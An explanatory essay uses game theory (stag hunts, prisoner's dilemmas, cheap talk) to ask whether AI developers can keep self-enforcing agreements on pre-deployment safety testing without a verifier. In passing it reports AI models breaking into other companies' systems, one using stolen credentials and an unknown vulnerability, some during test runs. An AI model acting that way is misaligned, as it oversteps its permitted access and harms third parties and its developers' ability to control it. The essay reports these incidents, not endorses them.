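# Self-enforcing agreements among AI developers on pre-deployment testing, without a verifier

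## Shared testing as a coordination game

A company that has built a new artificial intelligence (AI) model can hold it back until safety tests are done, or release it now and start earning. The choice is hard because it depends on what other companies do. If they also wait for tests, the company loses little by waiting, because nobody gains ground on anybody. If they don't, the company that waits loses customers to rivals with untested models and still faces the consequences of whatever those models do.

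Shared testing here means that developers put each new model through agreed safety tests and don't release it until the tests are done. By the autumn of 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three of the biggest developers, were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American brokers.

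A verification body has been discussed but does not yet exist. In the meantime, developers can talk to each other and sign pledges, but none of them can be certain whether another has tested. Can talk and pledges still lead them to shared testing? Economists have debated a version of this question since at least 1990 that is simple enough to work through by hand.

### What the tests cover and who benefits

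Pre-deployment testing covers several kinds of work. In the simplest kind, evaluators ask the model for dangerous instructions, abusive content or misleading information, and record whether it refuses, offers something safer or helps. In red-teaming, researchers try to break the model's safeguards through role-play, trick instructions or repetition. Some companies add reviews by outside experts. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, from November 2026, describes these methods and notes that much of the testing happens inside the companies that build the models. It also reports Anthropic's complaint that tests that use single prompts and count refusals may miss how a model behaves in real situations, for instance as a conversation develops. Two developers can both say they tested a model and mean very different things, which is one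 reason for them to agree on the tests in advance.

Testing can delay a model's release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass at each step from research to internal use to public release, and acknowledges that the company's requirements slow releases. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, according to the company's head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "costly delays" that his company had accepted by late November.

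The closer the competition, the more a developer loses by delaying. Anthropic had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot when only a few months often separate the leading American companies. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what a company may gain by being first: customers who find it a nuisance to switch later, and an early claim on scarce data, hardware and staff. It also notes that latecomers have advantages, such as being able to use the leader's research without paying for it. If those advantages are large enough, most of the pressure to skip tests goes away, along with much of the coordination problem.

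One developer's tests can benefit another developer by preventing harm that would reach it. Only harm that affects developers counts in the game between them, because they are the only players. The usual argument for product safety is about harm to customers and bystanders. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians, for example, and since they aren't paying customers, the manufacturer has too little reason to worry about them. Economists call such a harm a negative externality.

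Some of it comes back directly. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, itself an AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar admissions from Anthropic, Meta and Google over the next two months. (An awkward detail: those three companies found their break-ins in test runs. Testing that a company does badly can cause the harm it is meant to catch.)

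Harm can also spread through public trust. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American nuclear industry created and paid for its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) uses the case to argue that companies have more reason to cooperate when one company's failure hurts the whole industry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the extreme case, in which two firms compete to build better AI and a single disaster ends the profits of both.

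### The stag hunt

In the standard example of this sort of problem, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch rabbits alone. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other chases rabbits gets nothing. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, take the hunters' payoffs from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who used the example to argue that a promise to hunt the stag conveys no information. With developers in place of hunters, the table looks like this.

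| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| A skips | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Each cell lists developer A's payoff first and developer B's second. Testing means carrying out the agreed tests in full, and skipping means releasing without doing so. Each developer chooses without knowing the other's choice.

If both developers test, each gets 9, because neither loses ground and people have some reason to trust the industry. If both skip testing, each gets 7, because neither loses ground but either untested model could cause an accident that hurts both companies. A developer that tests alone gets 0, because it loses its customers and still bears the risk from its rival's model. The rival gets 8, because it gains those customers but its own model is still untested. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what any company earns, and small changes to them can matter a great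 deal.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both developers test, A would drop from 9 to 8 by switching to skipping, and the same holds for B. If both skip, either would drop from 7 to 0 by switching to testing. If only one tests, either developer would do better by copying the other. The game therefore has two equilibria, both testing and both skipping. This makes it a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, mutual cooperation is best for everyone, and cooperating alone is the worst outcome. Some authors call it an assurance game, which is perhaps the better name because the players lack assurance that others will cooperate.

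How much assurance does a developer need? Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will test. If A tests, it gets 9 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so testing is worth 9p. If A skips, it gets 8 with probability p and 7 otherwise, so skipping is worth 8p + 7(1 − p). Testing is at least as good when

9p ≥ 8p + 7(1 − p),

which simplifies to 8p ≥ 7, or p ≥ 7/8. Developer A should test only if it is at least 87.5% confident that B will.

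That is a lot of confidence to have in a competitor. The reason is easier to see if one looks at what A stands to gain and lose. When B tests, A gains 1 by testing too (9 rather than 8). When B skips, A loses 7 by testing (0 rather than 7). A bet that wins 1 and loses 7 has to come off seven times in eight to break even. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which each developer tests at random with probability exactly 7/8. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, gives it low predictive value, and it's not hard to see why: a slight loss of confidence on either side is enough to tip that side into skipping.)

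John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways to compare the stable outcomes. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other one does, and risk-dominant if it is the safer of the two when each player is unsure what the other will do. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000), which reports experiments with these payoffs, classes the stag outcome (both test) as payoff-dominant and the rabbit outcome (both skip) as risk-dominant. If a developer knows nothing about its rival and assumes it is equally likely to test or skip, testing is worth 4.5 on average and skipping is worth 7.5. Both developers prefer the outcome where both test, but each will skip if it is too unsure that the other will test.

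Askell and colleagues write the same inequality with letters in place of numbers and derive from it five things that make cooperation easier. One is trust, meaning a higher p. The other four are changes to the payoffs: a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a worse result when nobody cooperates.

Raising the payoff for joint testing by one point, to 10, lowers the necessary confidence from 87.5% to about 78%, while raising the lone tester's payoff by one point lowers it only to about 86%. But the lone tester's payoff has far more room to rise because it starts at 0. At 5, the necessary confidence is two thirds, and above 6, testing becomes the risk-dominant choice. If only the joint-testing payoff changed, it would have to exceed 15 to have that effect. OpenAI's 2019 post gives an example of protection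 for those who comply in the electronics industry. Manufacturers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so one that complied had little to fear from one that didn't.

### Six developers

Real agreements have more than two parties. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments with six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Suppose the game has six developers, and shared testing succeeds only if all six test. A developer that tests gets 9 if the other five all test and 0 if any of them skips. A developer that skips gets 8 if the other five all test and 7 if any of them skips.

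The inequality doesn't change, except that p is now the probability that all five others test, which must still be at least 7/8. If the five choose independently and each tests with probability q, the probability that all of them test is q⁵. Each developer must therefore expect each of the others to test with a probability of at least the fifth root of 7/8, or about 97.4%.

The level of trust that was just enough between two developers is far too low among six. If each of the other five tests with probability 87.5%, the chance that they all do is only about 51%, and the expected payoff is 4.6 for testing and 7.5 for skipping. Even a 95% probability for each is too low. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation among artificial agents, also argues that cooperation is harder in larger groups, and cites David Hume, who doubted that a thousand people could ever agree on a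 joint undertaking.

The 97.4% figure depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that developers choose independently. They read the same news, hire from the same pool and may have signed the same document, so their choices might well be correlated. In the extreme case, where the other five all test or all skip, 87.5% confidence that the group will test is enough. A public agreement might therefore help by linking the developers' choices to each other, which has little to do with enforcement.

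The other assumption is that one developer skipping the tests is enough to make shared testing fail. In the stag hunts that Avramopoulos describes, a cooperator may lose out if *sufficiently many* others fail to join, which could mean more than one. If the payoffs for testing and skipping depend on whether at least four of the other five developers test, each needs to test with a probability of only about 87%, almost exactly the two-developer figure. Whether shared testing can survive one holdout therefore matters about as much as how many developers there are. One holdout may be too many when the concern is a catastrophe that any untested model could cause, but perhaps not when the concern is public trust in the industry.

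### When skipping alone pays more

The analysis so far assumes that a developer prefers testing together with its rival (a payoff of 9) to skipping while the rival tests (8). That might be wrong, because a head start of several months could be very valuable. If the payoff for skipping alone is 11 instead of 8 and the other payoffs stay the same, a developer does better by skipping when its rival tests.

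| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 9, 9 | 0, 11 |
| A skips | 11, 0 | 7, 7 |

If B tests, A gets 11 by skipping and 9 by testing. If B skips, A gets 7 by skipping and 0 by testing. Skipping is better for A in both cases, so its choice doesn't depend on what it expects B to do. The same is true for B, so both skip and get 7 each, although they would get 9 each if both tested. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to skip.

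Repeating the earlier calculation with the new payoffs shows that testing is at least as good as skipping only if 9p ≥ 11p + 7(1 − p). This requires p ≥ 7/5, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. As the payoff for skipping alone rises from 8 to 9, the confidence needed to justify testing rises from 87.5% to 100%, and above 9 no level of confidence is enough.

According to *Escaping the State of Nature*, players in a stag hunt defect out of fear, while players in a prisoner's dilemma defect out of both fear and greed. Reassurance can deal with fear, but a developer with the payoffs in the second table would skip testing even if it were certain that its rival would test. Askell and colleagues observe that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not every change that solves the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma.

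*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it may not settle which game describes pre-deployment testing, because a developer deciding whether to test is arguably both racing for capability and choosing whether to adopt a safe practice.

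The risk of an accident can also change the game. In each round of the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. Two unsafe players also do better than two safe ones, getting 2 each instead of 1, so a single round is what game theorists call Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, as each unsafe player builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe end with 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe average 68 each before accounting for that risk, and fall behind the safe pair once it passes about 13%.

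Fudenberg and Koh get a similar result from a richer model, in which firms choose at every moment how fast to develop. When the danger of disaster is low, flat-out racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint isn't. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing isn't. In between, both are, much as in the stag hunt. So two people who agree entirely about how companies behave could still disagree about which game AI developers are in, simply because they disagree about how dangerous the models are. (Which table fits better is partly a matter of evidence, and the developers' record comes later.)

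### Talk, charters and checking

Developers can talk before they choose. Game theorists call this cheap talk when the messages bind nobody, can't be checked, and don't directly change anyone's payoff. But as Farrell and Rabin point out, people respond to what they hear, and their responses can change payoffs a great deal.

Farrell and Rabin give two criteria for whether a listener should believe a promise. A promise is self-committing if the sender wants to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the listener to believe it only when the sender means to keep it. "We will test" is self-committing in the stag hunt, because a developer whose rival believes it and tests in response does better by testing too, but it is not self-committing in the prisoner's dilemma.

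A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps out of its own interest, without an outside enforcer. An agreement to skip testing would be self-enforcing under either table. An agreement to test could be self-enforcing in the stag hunt if the parties trust each other enough, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. However, developers release models repeatedly, so a company might test now to keep its rivals testing later. The strength of this incentive depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much weight a developer gives to the next release relative to the present one.

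A charter is more formal than talk because it is a public, voluntary set of rules that members sign, with stated consequences for breaking them. Actual documents don't always include those consequences. Ten AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026 and agreed to permit some independent testing, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

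A verifier is a party that can establish whether a developer did the agreed tests, and that the other developers trust to say so. Both halves matter. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's plan to give four outside evaluators access to unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems, which could go a long way towards the first half. It doesn't follow that Google or Meta would take the evaluators' word for it. (Elon Musk's suggestion, which ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) reports, was that rivals test each other's models.)

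Without a verifier, a developer can commit hidden defection, which means skipping agreed tests without the other parties observing it. Askell and colleagues warn that cooperation comes in degrees and that the line between keeping and breaking an agreement may be blurry, so a developer could also defect by running a shortened set of tests and announcing that it had tested. The detection probability, d, is the chance per release that a skipped test comes to light. It can be low without being zero, because employees talk and models misbehave in public.

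There are four views about what developers can achieve under these conditions. One is that talk is enough, because developers who would all rather test together mainly need to tell each other so. A second view, based on Aumann's argument, is that promises carry no information, because a developer that intends to skip testing has just as much reason to promise that it will test. A third is that a charter modelled on sport's antidoping rules can work even with weak policing, as long as members who break the rules have enough to lose when they are caught. The most pessimistic view is that secretly skipping tests defeats any such agreement, because developers can't respond to a skipped test that they never find out about.

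## The case that talk is enough

In the stag hunt, Farrell and Rabin "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to get both hunters to hunt the stag. They reject the view that costless talk never matters, but also the view that players who can talk will always reach the best outcome open to them, which hardly anyone holds. For AI developers, the equivalent claim is that if all of them really prefer testing together to skipping together, telling each other so will usually be enough to get them to test.

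### Why a rival might believe a promise

Suppose the developers face the first payoff table, and before either chooses, A tells B, "We will test our next model."

A's promise to test is self-committing because, if B believes it and tests, A gets 9 by testing and 8 by skipping. But it isn't self-signalling, because A would want B to believe it even if A planned to skip. If B tests, A gets 8 from skipping instead of 7. Aumann thought the promise therefore gave B no information about what A would do.

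In a stag hunt, A's only good reason to plan to skip testing is fear that B will skip. Once A has promised to test and thinks that B believes the promise and will test, that reason is gone, and A would get one point less by skipping than by testing. So a developer that makes a false promise and is believed would do better to keep it.

This only works if A is confident that B believes it. How confident? A faces the same bet as before, so it needs to be at least 87.5% sure that B will act on the message. A reply from B would help. Farrell and Rabin discuss a couple choosing between the opera and a prize fight, and expect that if both announce the same plan, they will regard the matter as agreed and carry it out. (That case is easier, because neither partner gains by lying about where they are going.)

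B could also ignore A altogether. A might then as well say anything, which makes B right to ignore it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd where the players share a language and have no reason to lie. They note that diners who refuse to presume that words mean anything usually end up without company. Real listeners start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

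The diners also show how talk selects an equilibrium. Two colleagues want to eat together, and their town has three good restaurants and a worse one by the railway station. Eating together is worth 3 to each of them at a good restaurant and 1 at the station. If they can't talk, they may both go to the station because each expects the other to. One sentence from either of them changes what both expect, and nothing else has to change for them to eat somewhere better. On this view, developers skip tests together because each expects the others to skip them.

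In Farrell and Rabin's other example, two firms share a market, and one proposes that both cut output. This proposal has the same weakness as a promise to test, since a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cut. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law. If such talk had no effect, there would be little reason to forbid it. But the example makes the case for talk among AI developers look stronger than it is. Each firm goes back to full production if the other cheats, which requires it to notice the cheating, whereas a developer may never notice that its rival skipped a test.

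Farrell (1988), as summarised in Crawford's *Modeling Strategic Communication* (2017), argued that communication may lead players to hunt the stag if they are rational and use language in roughly the ordinary way, even if they don't already expect each other to play an equilibrium. He also showed that communication doesn't, in general, guarantee that they reach any equilibrium.

Developers may agree that they should test but disagree about which tests to run. A company whose models are good at refusing dangerous requests would prefer tests of refusals, while one with strong security would prefer tests of security. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied a sharper conflict of this kind, in which several firms consider entering a market with room for only one. Talk helped the firms coordinate, but never completely if their interests conflicted even slightly.

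The damage from such a quarrel may be limited. Farrell and Rabin cite a 1994 result of Rabin's that, given enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least the payoff it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium. In effect, a player does no worse than if it gave up and let the other choose. If joint testing is worth 9 to a developer under its own preferred tests and 8.5 under its rival's, it loses only 0.5 by giving way.

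### Private assurances and public signatures

With more than two developers, it matters who hears a promise. If each of six developers privately promised the other five that it would test, developer A would know that all its rivals had promised. But A wouldn't know whether C had made the same promise to B, and B will test only if it expects C to test.

Suppose A has received sincere promises to test from all five rivals. It thinks each rival has a 95% chance of having heard from everybody, independently of the rest, and that a rival that hasn't will skip testing. The chance that all five have heard from everybody is then about 77%. A needs that chance to be 87.5% before it will test, so it skips testing.

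A public signing removes this doubt. Because the signatories watch one another sign, each knows what the others promised, knows that the others know it, and so on. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Askell and colleagues argue that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for getting cooperation started, and that developers may do lasting harm by wrongly believing that they don't share one. They think such common knowledge is especially important between countries with different languages and cultures. As an example of a statement that steadies expectations, they cite the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories undertook to avoid an arms race, but they admit that such commitments were still abstract.

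Signing an agreement only ensures that no developer skips testing because it is mistaken about what another developer has heard. It doesn't make the developers any more sincere.

### Players who think only a few steps ahead

Much of the reasoning so far is circular. A tests because it expects B to test, and B tests because it expects A to. Crawford doubts that people reason this way when they first meet a situation, and prefers a level-k model. A level-0 player follows some naive rule, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on for a few steps. Researchers usually estimate that most people are at levels 1 to 3 and almost nobody is at level 0, which serves mainly as a starting point for the other players' reasoning.

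Without talk, the model predicts that every developer above level 0 will skip testing. A level-0 developer chooses at random, and skipping is the better reply to a random rival, so a level-1 developer skips. A level-2 developer expects its rival to skip and therefore skips too, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level.

When one developer can make an announcement, Crawford assumes that a level-0 speaker tells the truth and that a level-0 listener ignores the announcement and chooses at random. A level-1 speaker expects to be ignored, so it says that it will skip testing, and skips. A level-1 listener believes the speaker and does the same as the speaker says it will do. A level-2 speaker expects to be believed, so it says that it will test, and tests. A level-2 listener expects to hear "skip", but if it hears "test" it tests, because it recognizes that the promise is self-committing.

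Whether an announcement leads to joint testing therefore depends on the level of the developer who makes it. If half of all developers are at level 1 and half are higher, an announcement by a randomly chosen developer leads to joint testing half the time.

Messages in both directions do better in the model that Tore Ellingsen and Robert Östling published in 2010, which Crawford summarises. A level-1 developer that only speaks is bound to skip. If it also hears a message, it takes the message at face value, so it may well end up testing. Further rounds of talk add nothing. (They do help when the players disagree about which equilibrium they want, as with the choice of tests.)

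These results depend a good deal on the truthful speaker at level 0. Higher-level players need not be honest by nature, but each reasons upwards from someone who is. Crawford defends this assumption by arguing that people who share a language start from the literal meanings of words. That habit can also help liars. Before the D-Day landings of 1944, the Allies deceived the Germans by faking preparations for an invasion at Calais. Crawford explains this with a closely related model in which the speaker and listener want opposite things. The habit therefore helps developers only as far as their interests agree.

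### Signals with no built-in meaning

Talk may work even between players who share no language and do no reasoning. This is surprising because, in the best-known theories of signalling, a signal is credible when it is hard for some senders to produce. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms traces this idea to the economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi. An antelope's high leap is informative to a predator because a slow antelope can't manage it, and a degree in classics may be informative to an employer for much the same reason. On these theories, a developer's statement that it will test would have little credibility, because any developer can make it.

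In 1990 Arthur Robson proposed a way round this, which he called the secret handshake. Suppose pairs from a large population meet at random, play the stag hunt and gradually copy whoever does best. At first everyone skips and gets 7. A newcomer who tests gets 0, and testing spreads only if testers already make up more than seven eighths of the population. Newcomers do better if they make some arbitrary signal, test with anyone who makes the same signal, and skip with everyone else. They then get 7 against the old population and 9 against each other. If they make up a share x of the population, they average 7 + 2x, which is more than the 7 everyone else gets, however small x is.

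An impostor could make the signal and then skip testing. Newcomers get 9 against each other and 0 against an impostor, while impostors get 8 against a newcomer and 7 against each other. Newcomers therefore do better as long as they outnumber impostors by more than seven to one. This is the same demanding ratio as in the original game, but it now applies only to players who make the signal, so a handful of players can meet it. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an impostor gets 11 against a newcomer and always does better, so the handshake eventually stops working.

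In 2002 Brian Skyrms studied how such signals affect a population playing the stag hunt. He found that they greatly change the range of starting points from which the population ends up hunting stag. This happens even when the signals mean nothing by the end, because they carry information for long enough to change the outcome.

Six AI companies are a small population and don't meet in random pairs, but they do copy each other, and the handshake suggests how joint testing might start among them. Two or three developers could test with each other while treating everyone else as before, and they would lose little if nobody joined them. They would still need some protection from outsiders' untested models, because a developer that holds back a release puts itself at a disadvantage against all its rivals, including those outside the group.

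### Group size, cost and perceived risk

Much of the talk about AI has consisted of published principles. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) cite a survey that found 84 documents of ethical principles for AI, most issued since 2016. They also cite a study in which a code of ethics had almost no effect on what technology professionals did. They ask when such proposals might attract cooperation without enforcement.

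The model has a population of 100, divided into groups of up to 20. Each member of a group starts with an endowment of 1 and either cooperates, at a cost c, or doesn't. If enough members cooperate, nobody loses anything further. If too few do, with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m of the endowment. Members tend to copy those who are doing better, with some random error.

A member's own choice changes the result only when the group is exactly one cooperator short. Cooperating therefore pays when

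(chance of being the deciding member) × rm > c.

This explains why LaCroix and Mohseni find that small groups do better. Suppose rm is 0.5, half of a group must cooperate for it to succeed, and half the population cooperates. In a group of two, the chance of being the deciding member is 50%, so cooperating is worthwhile if it costs less than 25% of the endowment. In a group of six, the chance is about 31% and the cost must stay below about 16%. In a group of twenty, the figures are about 18% and 9%. Lower costs and greater perceived danger also favor cooperation.

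A rule that every developer must test is harder to establish than a looser rule, but it gives each developer a stronger reason to keep to it. If all six members of a group must cooperate, and each of the others does so with a probability of one half, a member has only a 3% chance of being the deciding one. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if it costs less than 1.6% of the endowment. LaCroix and Mohseni accordingly find that demanding thresholds make success unlikely. But once all six cooperate, each of them is decisive and will accept a cost of almost 50%. If three were enough, any additional cooperator would contribute without changing the outcome and could drop out.

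Based on the model, LaCroix and Mohseni recommend keeping the cost low, starting with small voluntary groups, and not combining too many demands in one document. They also suggest that exaggerating the danger may do less harm than understating it. That suggestion looks risky for anyone who relies on talk. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), two rival laboratories can share evidence of danger, but even good evidence may not lead them to act together if each suspects the other of inflating the risk. Exaggeration would give them grounds for that suspicion.

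The model leaves a large gap in the case that talk is enough, because LaCroix and Mohseni assume that those who say they will cooperate do so. They acknowledge in a note that cheap-talk signals can be uninformative or dishonest. They explain when developers might want to sign a set of rules, but not whether the signatories would then keep to them.

### Advice to AI developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote their paper on cooperation while working at OpenAI, one of the companies their advice concerns. They treat trust as something companies can build by talking about their intentions and being open about their actions. A statement that raises A's confidence in B from 85% to 88% is enough to make A test instead of skipping the tests. If B notices, it has reason to trust A more. OpenAI called this kind of mutual reinforcement a positive spiral, and proposed public commitments to a high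 standard of safety as one way to start it.

Loss of trust can spiral in the same way, which is why Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness after an apparent breach. They also worry that if everyone describes AI companies as caring only about profit, or as locked in a race, the companies may come to expect the worst of each other and behave accordingly.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. Although the promise on its own was only words, Askell and colleagues cite it as a step that a company can take against a harmful race.

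They present improving what companies believe about each other as one of four strategies, alongside joint research, outside oversight, and rewards or penalties, and don't claim that talk is enough by itself. They suggest that companies open themselves to scrutiny in stages, so that none has much to gain by cheating at any one stage. This seems sensible, but it relies on more than talk, because each company must be able to see what the other did at the last stage before it risks the next one.

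*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats communication and commitment as separate problems. It discusses cooperation among people, machines and organisations in general, but the distinction also applies to AI companies. In one of its examples, a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the road. The driver would gladly let the cars behind go past if their drivers could commit to not taking the space. Everyone already understands the situation, so further explanation wouldn't help. If releasing an untested model while a rival waits is like taking the parking space, developers need a way to bind themselves, but if the problem is only one of communication, talking is enough.

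### A stag hunt that everyone recognises

The case for talk therefore depends on the developers being in a stag hunt. It also depends on the much stronger assumption that they all know this about each other.

Suppose B has the stag hunt's payoffs but isn't sure that A does. A might instead get 11 by skipping alone, as in the second table. A developer with those payoffs will say "we will test" as readily as any other, and then skip. Even if every developer with stag hunt payoffs keeps its promises, B should test only if it thinks the chance that A has those other payoffs is at most one in eight. With six developers, if the doubts are independent, that chance must be no more than about 2.6% for each of the other five.

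Mistaken suspicion has the same effect as greed. A and B may both have stag hunt payoffs, and A may know this about B. But if A thinks B sees a one-in-five chance that A is greedy, A should expect B to skip testing no matter what A says. A should then skip testing too, even though each would have kept a promise to test if the other had believed it.

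## The case that promises carry no information

A promise to test should reassure a rival only if a developer that planned to skip testing would be less likely to make that promise. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, Aumann (1990) argued that a player who planned to defect would promise to cooperate just as readily as one who planned to cooperate, even in a stag hunt, where both players do best if both cooperate.

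Suppose A promises to test. If A intends to test, it wants B to test too, because A then gets 9 instead of 0. If A intends to skip testing, it still wants B to test, because A then gets 8 instead of 7. A would make the promise in either case, so if B thought beforehand that A was 60% likely to test, it should still think so afterwards.

A may plan to skip because it doubts that B will believe its promise. On Farrell's view, a developer with these payoffs has no reason to skip once it expects to be believed. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, describe a speaker who thinks the listener will probably ignore the promise and play safe, but might believe it. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will believe the promise and test, testing is worth 4.5 to A. Promising to test and then skipping is worth 7.5, while skipping without a promise is worth 7 if B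 skips when it hears nothing. So A's best plan is to promise and skip.

A would have tested if it had been surer of B, so it isn't acting out of greed. But B can follow the same reasoning, which gives B a good reason to ignore A's promise. A was therefore right to doubt that B would believe it.

### What would make the promise informative

A's promise to test is self-committing, since A would want to keep it if B believed it, but it is not self-signalling, since A also wants B to believe it when it is false. A wants this because a developer that skips testing gains one point when its rival tests.

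Now take one point away from each developer whenever its rival tests.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 8, 8 | 0, 7 |
| A skips | 7, 0 | 7, 7 |

Testing is worth 8p to A and skipping is worth 7, so A still needs to be 87.5% confident that B will test. But a developer that plans to skip now gets 7 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by lying and Aumann's objection no longer applies. It loses nothing by lying either, but if it got 6 when its rival tested, it would want its rival to know that it planned to skip. Each developer has more reason to believe the other than in the original table, even though both get less from testing together.

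### Whether a skipper gains from its rival's tests

For AI developers, the strength of the objection therefore depends on whether a company that skips testing is better off when its rival tests. Aumann's example was about hunters, and Baliga and Morris wrote about firms deciding whether to invest. The discussion below applies their condition to AI companies and does not report a finding about those companies.

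A developer that skips testing can gain in two obvious ways if its rival tests. The rival releases later, which gives the developer more time to win customers. The rival's model is also less likely to cause an accident that turns the public against the whole industry, so the developer gets some of the benefit of testing without doing any. Both gains give a developer a reason to promise to test even if it plans not to, which makes the promise less believable.

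A developer that skips testing could also lose when its rival tests. The rival can advertise its testing, and large customers may start asking why the other company hasn't done the same. If customers cared enough, the skipper would rather nobody tested, and only developers that meant to test would want to promise it. But this requires customers to know who has tested, and without a verifier the skipper can claim that it tested too. The skipper is therefore probably still better off when its rival tests, as Aumann's argument requires.

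The gain from a false promise could also disappear if breaking it led to a large enough loss later. Farrell and Rabin note that an offer to collude would be self-signalling if a firm that cheated ended up much worse off during the punishment than if the firms had never colluded. In the first payoff table, a false promise gains the skipper one point, so to be deterred it would have to expect to lose more than one point afterwards. The expected loss depends on how likely anyone is to find out.

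### When developers don't know each other's payoffs

If the developers know each other's payoffs, theory alone can't easily settle the disagreement between Farrell and Aumann. Testing together and skipping together are both equilibria, and the two economists disagree about which statements a sensible listener would believe. Experiments haven't clearly settled it either, though *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports results that support Aumann. Baliga and Morris found that theory gives a firmer answer when the listener is unsure of the speaker's payoffs.

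In their example, two firms each decide whether to invest in, say, new software. Investing brings a firm 100 if both do it and nothing otherwise. It costs either 90 or 110, and a firm with a cost of 110 will never invest. Both firms know that firm 2's cost is 90. Only firm 1 knows its own cost, and firm 2 thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is 110. The most that firm 2 can expect from investing is

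4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10.

It therefore doesn't invest, and neither does firm 1, although four times out of five both would have gained.

Baliga and Morris then let firm 1 announce its cost. The result depends on the spillover, x, the amount a firm gains or loses when the other invests, whether or not it invests itself. If x is −1, a high-cost firm would rather firm 2 didn't invest, so it tells the truth. Firm 2 can then believe a firm that says its cost is low, and both invest. If x is +1, a high-cost firm gains by saying that its cost is low. Firm 2 can't tell whether firm 1's cost is really low, and neither firm invests in any equilibrium. Raising x from −1 to +1 makes joint investment more valuable to both firms, but it also prevents them from using announcements to arrange it.

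The general result has a short proof. Suppose that the listener has two options, and that every type of speaker (a type is a speaker with a particular set of payoffs) prefers the same one. If one message made the listener more likely to choose that option than another, every type would send the more effective message. So all the messages that speakers actually send must have the same effect, which means that talking doesn't change the listener's choice.

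The greedy developer that would get 11 by being the only one to skip testing fits this description. It wants B to test, just as an ordinary developer does, so both kinds promise to test and the promise doesn't change B's suspicion.

Baliga and Morris credit V. Bhaskar with observing that only the preferences of the type that will never invest matter here. If that type would rather the other firm didn't invest, talk can work even though every other type has a positive spillover. Among AI developers, that type is the company that will skip testing no matter what. Such a company presumably cares a great deal about a head start, so it also gains the most when its rival waits.

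The proof covers only the case in which one side talks. In *Cheap Talk and Co-ordination with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Morris (1998) had claimed more broadly that talk can't help when each player's preference about the other's action is independent of its own action and type. In the 2002 paper, they admit one of their earlier propositions was false and give an example in which both firms talk and learn something.

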